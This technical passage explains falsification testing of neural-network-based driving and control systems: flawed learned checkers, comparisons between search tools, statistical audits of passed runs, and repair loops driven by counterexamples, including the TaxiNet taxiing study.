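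If a language model wrote the checker, the requirement may be too loose. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies of software checks produced with language models. Of these, 38 reported checks too weak to catch the faults they should, and 11 reported checks so strict that they reject correct behavior. These counts show how often researchers reported each problem, not how often it occurs. But the leading safeguard is to run each check and discard it if it fails to compile or rejects behavior known to be correct. This removes checks that are too strict but leaves those that are too loose.

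If a checker's scores lead the search away from a hazard, the search can miss it even though the checker would recognize it. Suppose a falsifier varies only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. If the van hides the pedestrian throughout, the checker's network detects nobody and records a distance of 50 meters. The scores below are invented.

| Pedestrian steps out at (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
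|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True robustness | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Learned robustness | 9 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 50 | −1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The only collision is at 5 seconds, and the checker would report it if the search reached it. But a search that always moves to the neighboring time with the lower score can miss it. If it starts at 0, it stops at 1 second, because the learned score rises from there toward the collision. If it starts at 7 or 8, it has no lower-scoring neighbor to move to. Only three of the nine starting points lead to the collision with the learned score, compared with all nine with the true score.

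*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) calls a fitness landscape rugged if it has several local optima and neighboring scores are poorly correlated, and neutral where changing the test doesn't change its score. One remedy is to guide the search with a second measure in addition to the score. FalsifyAI, a tool described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), keeps inputs that increase a coverage measure of a neural controller, then searches near them for low robustness.

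### What one falsifier misses, another may find

Searches miss hazards even with a perfect checker. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, built neural controllers for nine industrial control systems and tested four search methods on the neural and the traditional versions. Each method had 30 trials per system and up to 300 simulations per trial. Every method failed in all 30 trials on some system that another method could falsify. Two versions of an engine's fuel controller are enough to show this:

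| Successful trials out of 30 | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional controller | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Neural controller (trained with PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first two methods ran in one falsification tool and the last two in another, so differences between the tools may explain part of the pattern.

Later comparisons had similar results. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the established tool PSY-TaLiRo and their own tool, Synthify, on eight systems with neural controllers. Synthify searches with a simple, fast imitation of the neural controller. On three of the systems, PSY-TaLiRo found no violation, while Synthify found one in every trial.

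A search that finds violations can still miss most of what is wrong with a system. When a specification joins several requirements with "and", the search tends to keep finding violations of whichever requirement is easiest to violate. On a simulated platoon of four cars, PSY-TaLiRo found a violation in 42 percent of trials, but these violations covered only 7 percent of the individual requirements. Synthify, which targets one requirement at a time, covered 76 percent. A team should therefore count violations separately for each requirement.

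In the 2026 competition, Khandait and colleagues again found that no tool was definitively better than the others. ARIsTEO, which searches a learned approximation of the system, found no counterexample in any of ten trials on three requirements that random sampling falsified every time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report similar gaps for their language-model falsifier, which found no counterexamples to two requirements about gear changes, where robustness takes only a few fixed values. FReaK, which fits a simpler model to the system, falsified both requirements in every trial, using fewer than nine simulations on average.

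In 2025, FReaK also falsified a requirement for a steam condenser with a neural controller in all ten trials. It did not enter in 2026, and no entrant that year found a violation of that requirement. A team that relied on the 2026 tools might have concluded that the condenser was safe.

*Part-X* (2021) presents a falsifier that estimates how much of the scenario space violates a requirement. It divides the space into regions and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness in each. In the 2026 competition, it gave an upper bound of zero on the violating share for a requirement about five cars driving in a line, although two other tools each falsified that requirement in eight of ten trials. For another requirement on the same cars, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it found violations itself in 19 of 20 trials. An upper bound of zero therefore does not show that there are no hazards.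 The violating share may be too small to register, or the Gaussian processes may be wrong where samples are sparse.

### Auditing the runs that passed

Checking a random sample of the passed runs gives a bound on the share that are hazardous, and this bound does not depend on such a model. If a share r of the passed runs is hazardous, the probability that a random sample of n runs contains no hazards is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1 percent and n at 300, that is about 5 percent. So if 300 sampled runs contain no hazards, the hazardous share is at most about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

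An upper bound of about 1% on the hazard rate still allows about 1,000 hazards among 100,000 passed runs. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many labels. In the earlier example of random sampling, the checker passed five hazards among 98,906 runs, and confirming a rate that low would take about 60,000 labels. A script can label that many runs if the simulator stores the true state. For requirements that only people can judge, a random audit can rule out only a checker that often misses hazards.

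The bound covers only the pool of runs that the tester sampled. A guided search concentrates on a few kinds of scenario, so its passed runs do not represent scenarios of other kinds. To learn about the whole scenario space, the tester has to draw new scenarios at random and simulate them.

People who know that every run in front of them has passed may look less carefully, so it helps to mix in reported runs and hide the verdicts. For example, in the evaluation of *ASEval* (2026), a tool for testing the security of software agents, a person labeled 200 runs without seeing the checker's verdicts. The runs were spread across those verdicts and several other categories. The checker had raised five false alarms and missed two of the 50 real failures.

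That rate applies to a sample in which a quarter of the runs were failures. According to the published figures, the checker missed a failure in 2 of the 147 runs it passed and was right about 48 of the 53 it reported. Suppose a falsifier's checker had the same error rates among passed runs and among reported runs, but passed 10,000 runs for every 100 it reported. It would find about 91 hazards and miss about 136, a detection rate of only 40 percent.

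### Sampling where hazards are likely

The tester can find more hazards with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious runs more heavily. Two useful signs are a small true distance to another road user and unstable detections, such as a pedestrian who vanishes from the object list and returns. The true distance is a useful clue even when the requirement concerns something else, such as whether the car's speed was sensible in snow. In this constructed audit, the tester divides 100,000 passed runs into three groups before labeling any:

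| Passed runs | Number | Labeled | Hazards found | Estimated hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance below 3 m | 1,000 | 150 | 6 | 40 |
| Unstable detections, true distance 3 m or more | 4,000 | 150 | 3 | 80 |
| All others | 95,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each group by its size, as with the score bands earlier, gives an estimate of 120 hazards, or 0.12 percent. Without the weights, the nine hazards found in 600 labels would give an estimate of 1,500. If the weighted estimate is right, a simple random sample of 600 would contain no hazards about half the time, leaving the tester none to study. The true total could still be far above 120, because finding no hazards in the largest group's 300 labels is consistent with up to about 950 hazards in that group.

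Small changes to a run that passed may also make it dangerous. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) started from runs without failures in the CARLA simulator. They looked for moments when another road user came close to the tested car or crossed its path, extracted a few seconds around each, and reran these clips with small changes to the nearest vehicle.

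With ten-second clips and up to four moments per run, this produced about 94 collisions for the driving system InterFuser. Repeating it around every second of every run produced 233, but these clips overlapped, so some of the collisions are probably repeats. Across two driving systems, choosing the moments from recorded positions and speeds led to 122 collisions, compared with 88 using SelfOracle, which flags unfamiliar images, and 53 choosing at random. This supports using the true distance to direct an audit. But some of the collisions may be spurious, because one of the changes gave the other vehicle a random steering angle, which could make it swerve into the tested car.

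Li and colleagues tested eight driving systems and found that skipping mild scenarios is unsafe even when the car has passed severe ones. All four end-to-end systems failed some tests that were easier than ones they had passed. These failures made up 1.7 to 7.3 percent of the tests in the affected types of scenario. Among the four modular systems, only Apollo had such failures, in 3.9 percent of its lane-change tests.

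Li and colleagues also warn that a car can pass a test by luck. Two cars that approach a merge at the same speed from sufficiently different distances will not collide, even if the tested car ignores the other one. A tester can identify such runs by simulating a car that keeps a constant speed. If that car also passes the test, the run is no evidence that the driving software would have reacted.

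### Searching for disagreement

If the requirement has a true-state version, a falsifier can search directly for hazards that the learned checker misses. It needs a score that is negative only when the true state violates the requirement and the learned checker passes the run:

score = max(true robustness, −learned robustness)

An existing falsifier can minimize this score like any other. Simply maximizing the gap between the two checkers would be less useful, because the gap can be large in a run without danger:

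| Run | True robustness | Learned robustness | Learned minus true | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected pedestrian, far from the car | +20 | +50 | +30 | +20 |
| Pedestrian in dark clothes, hit by the car | −1 | +50 | +51 | −1 |
| Collision that both checkers report | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Painted figure | +50 | −1 | −51 | +50 |

Each run with a negative score proves that the checker can miss that kind of hazard. The number of such runs does not show how often the checker misses such hazards, because the search deliberately looks for those runs. To estimate the rate, the tester has to draw scenarios at random from the conditions in which the car will operate and count the missed hazards.

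A search that finds no disagreement is weak evidence too, because it can get stuck like any other search. It also cannot find a hazard that the true-state requirement leaves out.

### Adding a second checker

Without a true-state version, a tester can compare the learned checker with another one that uses different sensors or training data. Suppose each checker misses 5 percent of hazards, and the tester reports a run if either checker flags it. The pair would miss 0.25 percent of hazards if their misses were independent, but 2.5 percent if the second checker misses half of the hazards that the first one misses. The pair also raises up to twice as many false alarms as one checker alone.

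A different type of sensor is likely to help more than a second network trained on similar images. A laser scanner emits its own light, so it can detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, though fog can degrade the readings from both the laser and the camera.

Measurements from closed-loop driving suggest that similar networks add little. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested monitors that try to predict when a steering network will drive off the track. The 265 failures occurred in severe weather, in moderate weather, or in sunshine with deliberately flawed networks. The monitors had to raise an alarm one to three seconds before a failure.

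ThirdEye uses heatmaps computed from the steering network. The dropout method repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. The ensemble compares the predictions of 50 separately trained networks. Both of these last two methods raise an alarm when the predictions vary too much.

| Monitor | Missed, severe weather | Missed, moderate weather | Missed, flawed networks | Missed, average | False share of alarms |
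|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 5% | 16% | 43% | 21% | 40% |
| ThirdEye | 6% | 25% | 5% | 12% | 76% |
| Dropout, 32 repetitions | 4% | 17% | 5% | 8% | 63% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0% | 10% | 7% | 6% | 4% |

SelfOracle probably missed so many failures of the flawed networks because the sunny images resembled the images it was trained on. An ensemble of only five networks also missed 6 percent of failures on average. Adding 45 networks trained on the same data greatly reduced false alarms but did not reduce the share of missed failures. Three seconds before failures in moderate weather, every method missed between 21 and 38 percent of them, though not necessarily the same ones.

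The rates are probably optimistic, because the study chose each method's alarm threshold using the same runs. But predicting a failure is harder than checking a finished run, so a falsifier's checker may do better.

### Choosing the threshold

A team with too many spurious reports may be tempted to report only runs with very low scores. The cost is easy to calculate for the earlier example with Gaussian errors, in which 100,000 random runs contain about 620 hazards:

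| Report a run if its measured margin is below | Spurious reports | Hazards reported | Hazards missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m | 13,880 | 560 | 60 | 4% |
| 0 m | 3,470 | 385 | 235 | 10% |
| −2 m | 510 | 160 | 460 | 24% |

Moving the threshold from 0 to −2 meters removes 85 percent of the spurious reports but nearly doubles the number of missed hazards. Precision rises, so a team that tracks only precision would consider this an improvement.

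The team can also keep the threshold at 0 and audit the runs between 0 and +2 meters as a separate group. In this example, about 1.6 percent of these runs are hazards, compared with 0.07 percent of the runs above +2 meters, so labeling a run from this group is about 22 times as likely to reveal a hazard. The audit still needs a sample of the highest-scoring runs, because no threshold near zero would flag the pedestrian in dark clothes, whose run scored +50.

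## Using the sorted counterexamples for repair

An audit of passed runs adds missed hazards to the reports that the team has already sorted. The verdict on each run determines what to repair:

| Verdict | Repair | Old runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checker raised a false alarm or missed a hazard | Correct the checker | Rescore all of them, including those that passed |
| The simulator caused the failure | Fix the simulator | Rerun the affected scenarios |
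| The scenario cannot occur, or no car could handle it | Narrow the scenario's parameter ranges | Remove those outside the new ranges |
| Perception errors exceeded the agreed tolerance | Retrain perception | Keep as tests |
| The car failed although perception stayed within tolerance | Change the planner or controller | Keep as tests |

Rescoring has to cover the passed runs too, because correcting one checker error can introduce another. Suppose the team raises the checker's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 so that the painted figure no longer counts as a pedestrian. A real pedestrian in fog, detected with a confidence of 0.6, then no longer counts either, and a run that was reported as a collision becomes a pass.

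Narrowing the ranges is right only for excluding unreasonable scenarios. If the car drives badly in fog, leaving fog out of the search improves the results without improving the car's driving.

### Finding shared conditions

One repair can often fix many counterexamples, so it helps to know what they have in common. According to *Tutorial / Case Studies* in the documentation for the VerifAI toolkit, the falsifier sorts its runs into an error table for violations and a safe table for everything else. Each row holds a run's scenario parameters and robustness. Dreossi and colleagues, who built the toolkit, also use the error table to steer the search toward conditions that have already produced failures.

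Clustering groups rows with similar parameters, so fifty runs with the same painted figure show up as one problem. Principal component analysis finds the combination of numerical parameters along which the rows vary most and gives each parameter a weight. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) applied it to 500 pictures that a car detector got wrong. The largest weights were 0.74 for the sideways position of the first car, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast. For categories such as car model and background, they counted combinations and found that a white car seen from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times.

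The weights are easy to misread. A large weight means that the failures are spread widely along that parameter, which may only reflect how widely the sampler varied it. The paper concludes that the detector is sensitive to the parameters with large weights, but its explanation elsewhere, that the detector fails whatever the parameter's value, is closer to the mathematics.

Comparing the error table with the safe table avoids this problem. In a constructed example, a tester draws 1,000 scenarios at random:

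| Condition | Error table | Safe table | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dark clothes | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Night, light clothes | 30 | 420 | 7% |
| Day | 30 | 420 | 7% |

Night runs fail more often than day runs only when the pedestrian wears dark clothes. This pattern is visible only when the safe runs are included. In the error table alone, darkness looks like the problem because 70 of the 100 failures happened at night.

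### One failure, two possible repairs

In one of VerifAI's tutorial cases, a car approaches traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when the estimate falls below 15 meters. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) show a failure in which the network estimated 14.5 meters when the cones were 30 meters away, which triggers the lane change at twice the intended distance.

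They list two repairs. The team can collect the images from the failure and retrain the network, or it can revise the controller's assumptions about the network and redesign the controller. An error of 15.5 meters exceeds any sensible tolerance, which favors retraining. But if the team cannot rule out such errors, the controller has to handle them. It could, for instance, reject an estimate that drops from 30 to 14.5 meters in a tenth of a second, because no car covers that distance so fast. This check would not help if the network underestimated the distance in every frame.

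Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, automate the redesign:

1. Assume that perception is accurate, and find controller settings that keep a simple model of the car safe.
2. Search the full simulation, with the real perception system, for violations.
3. Pair the true states in the violating runs with the perceived values, cluster the pairs, and fit an upper and a lower limit to the perceived values in each cluster.
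4. Find settings that keep the simple model safe for every perceived value within those limits, then return to step 2. Stop when the search finds no more violations.

In their braking example, the car must stop before the cones without being hit by the car behind. The controller has two settings: the distance below which it relies on the network's estimate, and the speed to which it slows when the cones seem farther away. These began at 25 meters and 7.02 meters per second. In the first counterexamples, the network estimated that distant cones were less than 25 meters away, so the car braked too early and was struck from behind. In the few that remained after one redesign, the broken-down vehicle was close in color to the cones. The whole process used 40 counterexamples and ended with settings of 16.5 meters and 7.6 meters per second, for which the falsifier found no further violations.

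In a lane-keeping example, the controller steers using the car's heading, which is known accurately, and a camera-based estimate of the car's distance from the lane center. After 11 counterexamples, the weight on heading had grown from 0.6 to 6.2 times the weight on the camera estimate.

Ghosh and colleagues assume zero error in any state outside the clusters, so their error model omits any error the falsifier doesn't find. If the falsifier never finds the pedestrian in dark clothes, for example, the method designs the controller as if the camera always detected that pedestrian.

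### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The detector in Dreossi and colleagues' 2018 study had a precision and recall (detection rate) of about 98 percent on ordinary test images. They generated new images, kept the ones it got wrong, and added 750 of these to its 1,500 training images. For comparison, ordinary augmentation added cropped, flipped and blurred copies of existing training images. They tested each retrained detector on a separate mixture of counterexamples:

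| Added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Altered copies of training images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples, random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 250 counterexamples chosen with the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

Cross-entropy sampling concentrates on regions where it has already found failures, which may explain its low recall. With the error table, the search found 329 misclassified images in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling.

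The test images were chosen because that detector had failed on them, so the first row is artificially low. Ordinary augmentation is a fairer baseline, and the gain in precision over it is 7 to 10 points. Some of that gain may come from adding new scenes, whether or not the detector had failed on them. Testing this would have required a detector trained on 750 new images chosen without regard to errors. The counterexamples were also only detector errors, so many might have been harmless in a moving car.

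### The TaxiNet study

The TaxiNet study included a comparison of that kind and evaluated the whole system. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into steering. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it with VerifAI in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not guess the gaps in the training data.

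Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Many tests started it off the line, so the requirement for these was to come within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. The scenarios varied the following:

- the time of day, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m.
- six types of cloud, with rain in a third of the runs
- the starting point, up to 2,000 meters along the runway and 8 meters to either side of the centerline
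- the heading, up to 30 degrees off

Fremont and colleagues chose these ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centerline in time.

TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55 percent of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent. Plotting robustness against each parameter revealed three problems. The aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off the runway when it started 1,350 to 1,500 meters along, where a second runway crosses and hides the markings. It also did badly between 2 and 3 p.m. under clear skies, although the images were bright and sharp.

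Comparing images from different times suggested that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon failures. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. To test this, the researchers fixed the aircraft's position and the weather, varied the time, and ran the tests with and without shadows. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared when they turned the shadows off. They also reran the counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so they retrained the network and left the controller unchanged.

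They generated new training sets of the same size as the original and kept the training settings unchanged:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random samples from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread (Halton) samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| More samples near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

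Retraining on the general scenario removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but not the problem at the intersection. For the last version, half the training images came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 meters, up from a fifth. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it typically still strayed several meters from the centerline. This version also did worse on the rest of the runway than the other retrained versions. Each row describes a single network, so differences of a few points between the retrained versions may be partly luck.

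Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. In an appendix to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, the researchers further trained the network that scored 82 percent, using 20 percent more images. It reached 85 percent with general images, stayed at 82 with images drawn from a learned distribution of failures, and fell to 73 with images of the intersection. A team should therefore also train a version on the same number of ordinary images before crediting an improvement to the counterexamples.

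Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14 percent failure rate is still far too high for an aircraft, though TaxiNet was a prototype and they completed only one round of repair. Seshia and colleagues later used simulated runs to train a monitor that switches from TaxiNet to a safe controller depending on conditions such as cloud type, time of day and starting position. The monitor therefore restricts the network to steering in a narrower range of conditions.

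The study trained and tested its networks in the same simulator, so its figures do not show how much performance on a real runway would improve. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) measured accuracy on real images for networks that label road and Martian terrain. Simulator images improved that accuracy more if a generative network had first made them look realistic.

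### Recent repair loops

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, repair driving models that respond badly when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They insert the vehicle and the pedestrian into reconstructions of real streets, and a rule-based driver supplies the correct path for training. Each scene has a control version without the pedestrian, in which the car should keep going. After each round, they generate more scenes with the pedestrian timings that the model handles worst.

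After five rounds, the share of planned paths that avoided the pedestrian at the critical moments rose from 39 to 77 percent for a model called ReCogDrive and from 26 to 58 percent for another called AutoVLA. These figures come from single planned paths. The share of closed-loop runs in which the car hit the pedestrian gives a different picture:

| Model | Before repair | After five rounds on planned paths | After two more rounds in closed loop |
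|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 44% | 10% | 5% |
| AutoVLA | 36% | 75% | 12% |

The first five repair rounds doubled AutoVLA's collision rate while its score on planned paths improved. ReCogDrive also drove a real van past a pedestrian dummy. It passed safely in one of five trials before repair, in four after the first five rounds, and in two after the closed-loop rounds. With so few trials, chance could explain all of these differences.

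Robots have shown large gains too. *F4R* (2026) describes a loop that reconstructs a robot's failures, retrains the robot and redeploys it. On a physical bowl-stacking task, success rose from 30 percent to 80, 90 and then 95 percent over three rounds. On a fruit-picking task, average success under four changed conditions rose from 46 to 90 percent.

Adding more failures to the training data does not always help. *RiskStage* (2026) fine-tuned three driving models on datasets ranging from no dangerous scenes to only dangerous scenes, and a larger share of dangerous scenes did not consistently improve closed-loop driving. When Luo and colleagues left out ordinary driving data, ReCogDrive's error on its original task rose by 41 percent. When ordinary driving made up half the data, the error rose by only 4 percent, and the model avoided pedestrians almost as well as it did without ordinary data.

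### Spurious counterexamples in the training data

Wrong labels do the most direct harm. If a team trains the car's detector on the painted figure with the checker's label, "pedestrian", the car learns to brake for painted figures. Using labels from the simulator's record avoids this. Maryam and colleagues found that the original label can stop being correct when an image is edited or generated, and training on such images with that label would teach the classifier mistakes.

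In an impossible scene, where a crash is unavoidable, the car gets the same penalty whatever it does, so it learns nothing about which action is better and may become overcautious. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) retrained a generator of dangerous traffic to favor scenes that a rule-based expert driver could survive. Unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds. Their complete method, which also matches the scenes to the car's current ability, needed up to 40.6 percent fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with.

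Bad training scenes can raise the score. Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive without each of two safeguards in turn. One safeguard is a set of validity checks that reject scenes where, for example, the pedestrian appears at the wrong moment.

| Training data | Planned paths that avoid the pedestrian | Plans that brake for the pedestrian once visible | Progress when there is no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
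| All safeguards | 75% | 17% | 67% |
| No validity checks | 80% | 10% | 62% |
| No control scenes | 94% | 4% | 22% |

Without control scenes, the model avoided nearly every pedestrian by slowing down everywhere. A team that tracked only collisions would have chosen this version. One of the validity checks could also remove the pedestrian in dark clothes from the training data, because it rejects any scene in which a standard detector fails to recognize the pedestrian.

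A checker trained on false reports may learn to pass only the painted figures from the last search. A guided search will then find others that it still reports, so the number of false reports may hardly change. Worse, the checker may learn to ignore any flat, dark figure, including a real person at night.

### Retesting after a repair

Rerunning the old counterexamples is necessary but not sufficient. A retrained network tends to memorize its training samples, as *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) points out, so the retest should include failures that the team held back from training. The repaired system may also fail in new places, so the team should run another search with new random starting points and the same budget as before.

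Dreossi and colleagues repeated their search after each retraining. Finding enough counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. This suggests failures were becoming rarer. But the best third-round detector had a precision of 84 percent on the held-back failures from the first round, down from 86 percent a round earlier. Old failures can return, so the team should keep them as tests.

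To measure the change in failure rate, the team also needs a random set of scenarios that it never uses for training or for choosing between versions. Luo and colleagues divided their scenes by original recording, which keeps near-copies of training scenes out of the test set. Running the old and new systems on the same scenarios shows what the repair fixed and what it broke. Suppose the repair turns 25 failures into passes and 10 passes into failures. If it had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The team would still need to diagnose the 10 new failures.

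The true-state checker must stay the same in both tests. If the team changes the checker and the car together, it cannot tell which change reduced the number of violations. If the checker contained a bug, the team should rescore the old system with the corrected checker before comparing the two systems.

That checker should also measure progress, because a repair that helps can look harmful if judged by collisions alone. LAW, a third model in Luo and colleagues' study, never hit a pedestrian before its repair, but it covered only 4 percent of the distance the rule-based driver did. After the repair, it hit the pedestrian in 2 percent of runs and got safely past in 42 percent, up from none.
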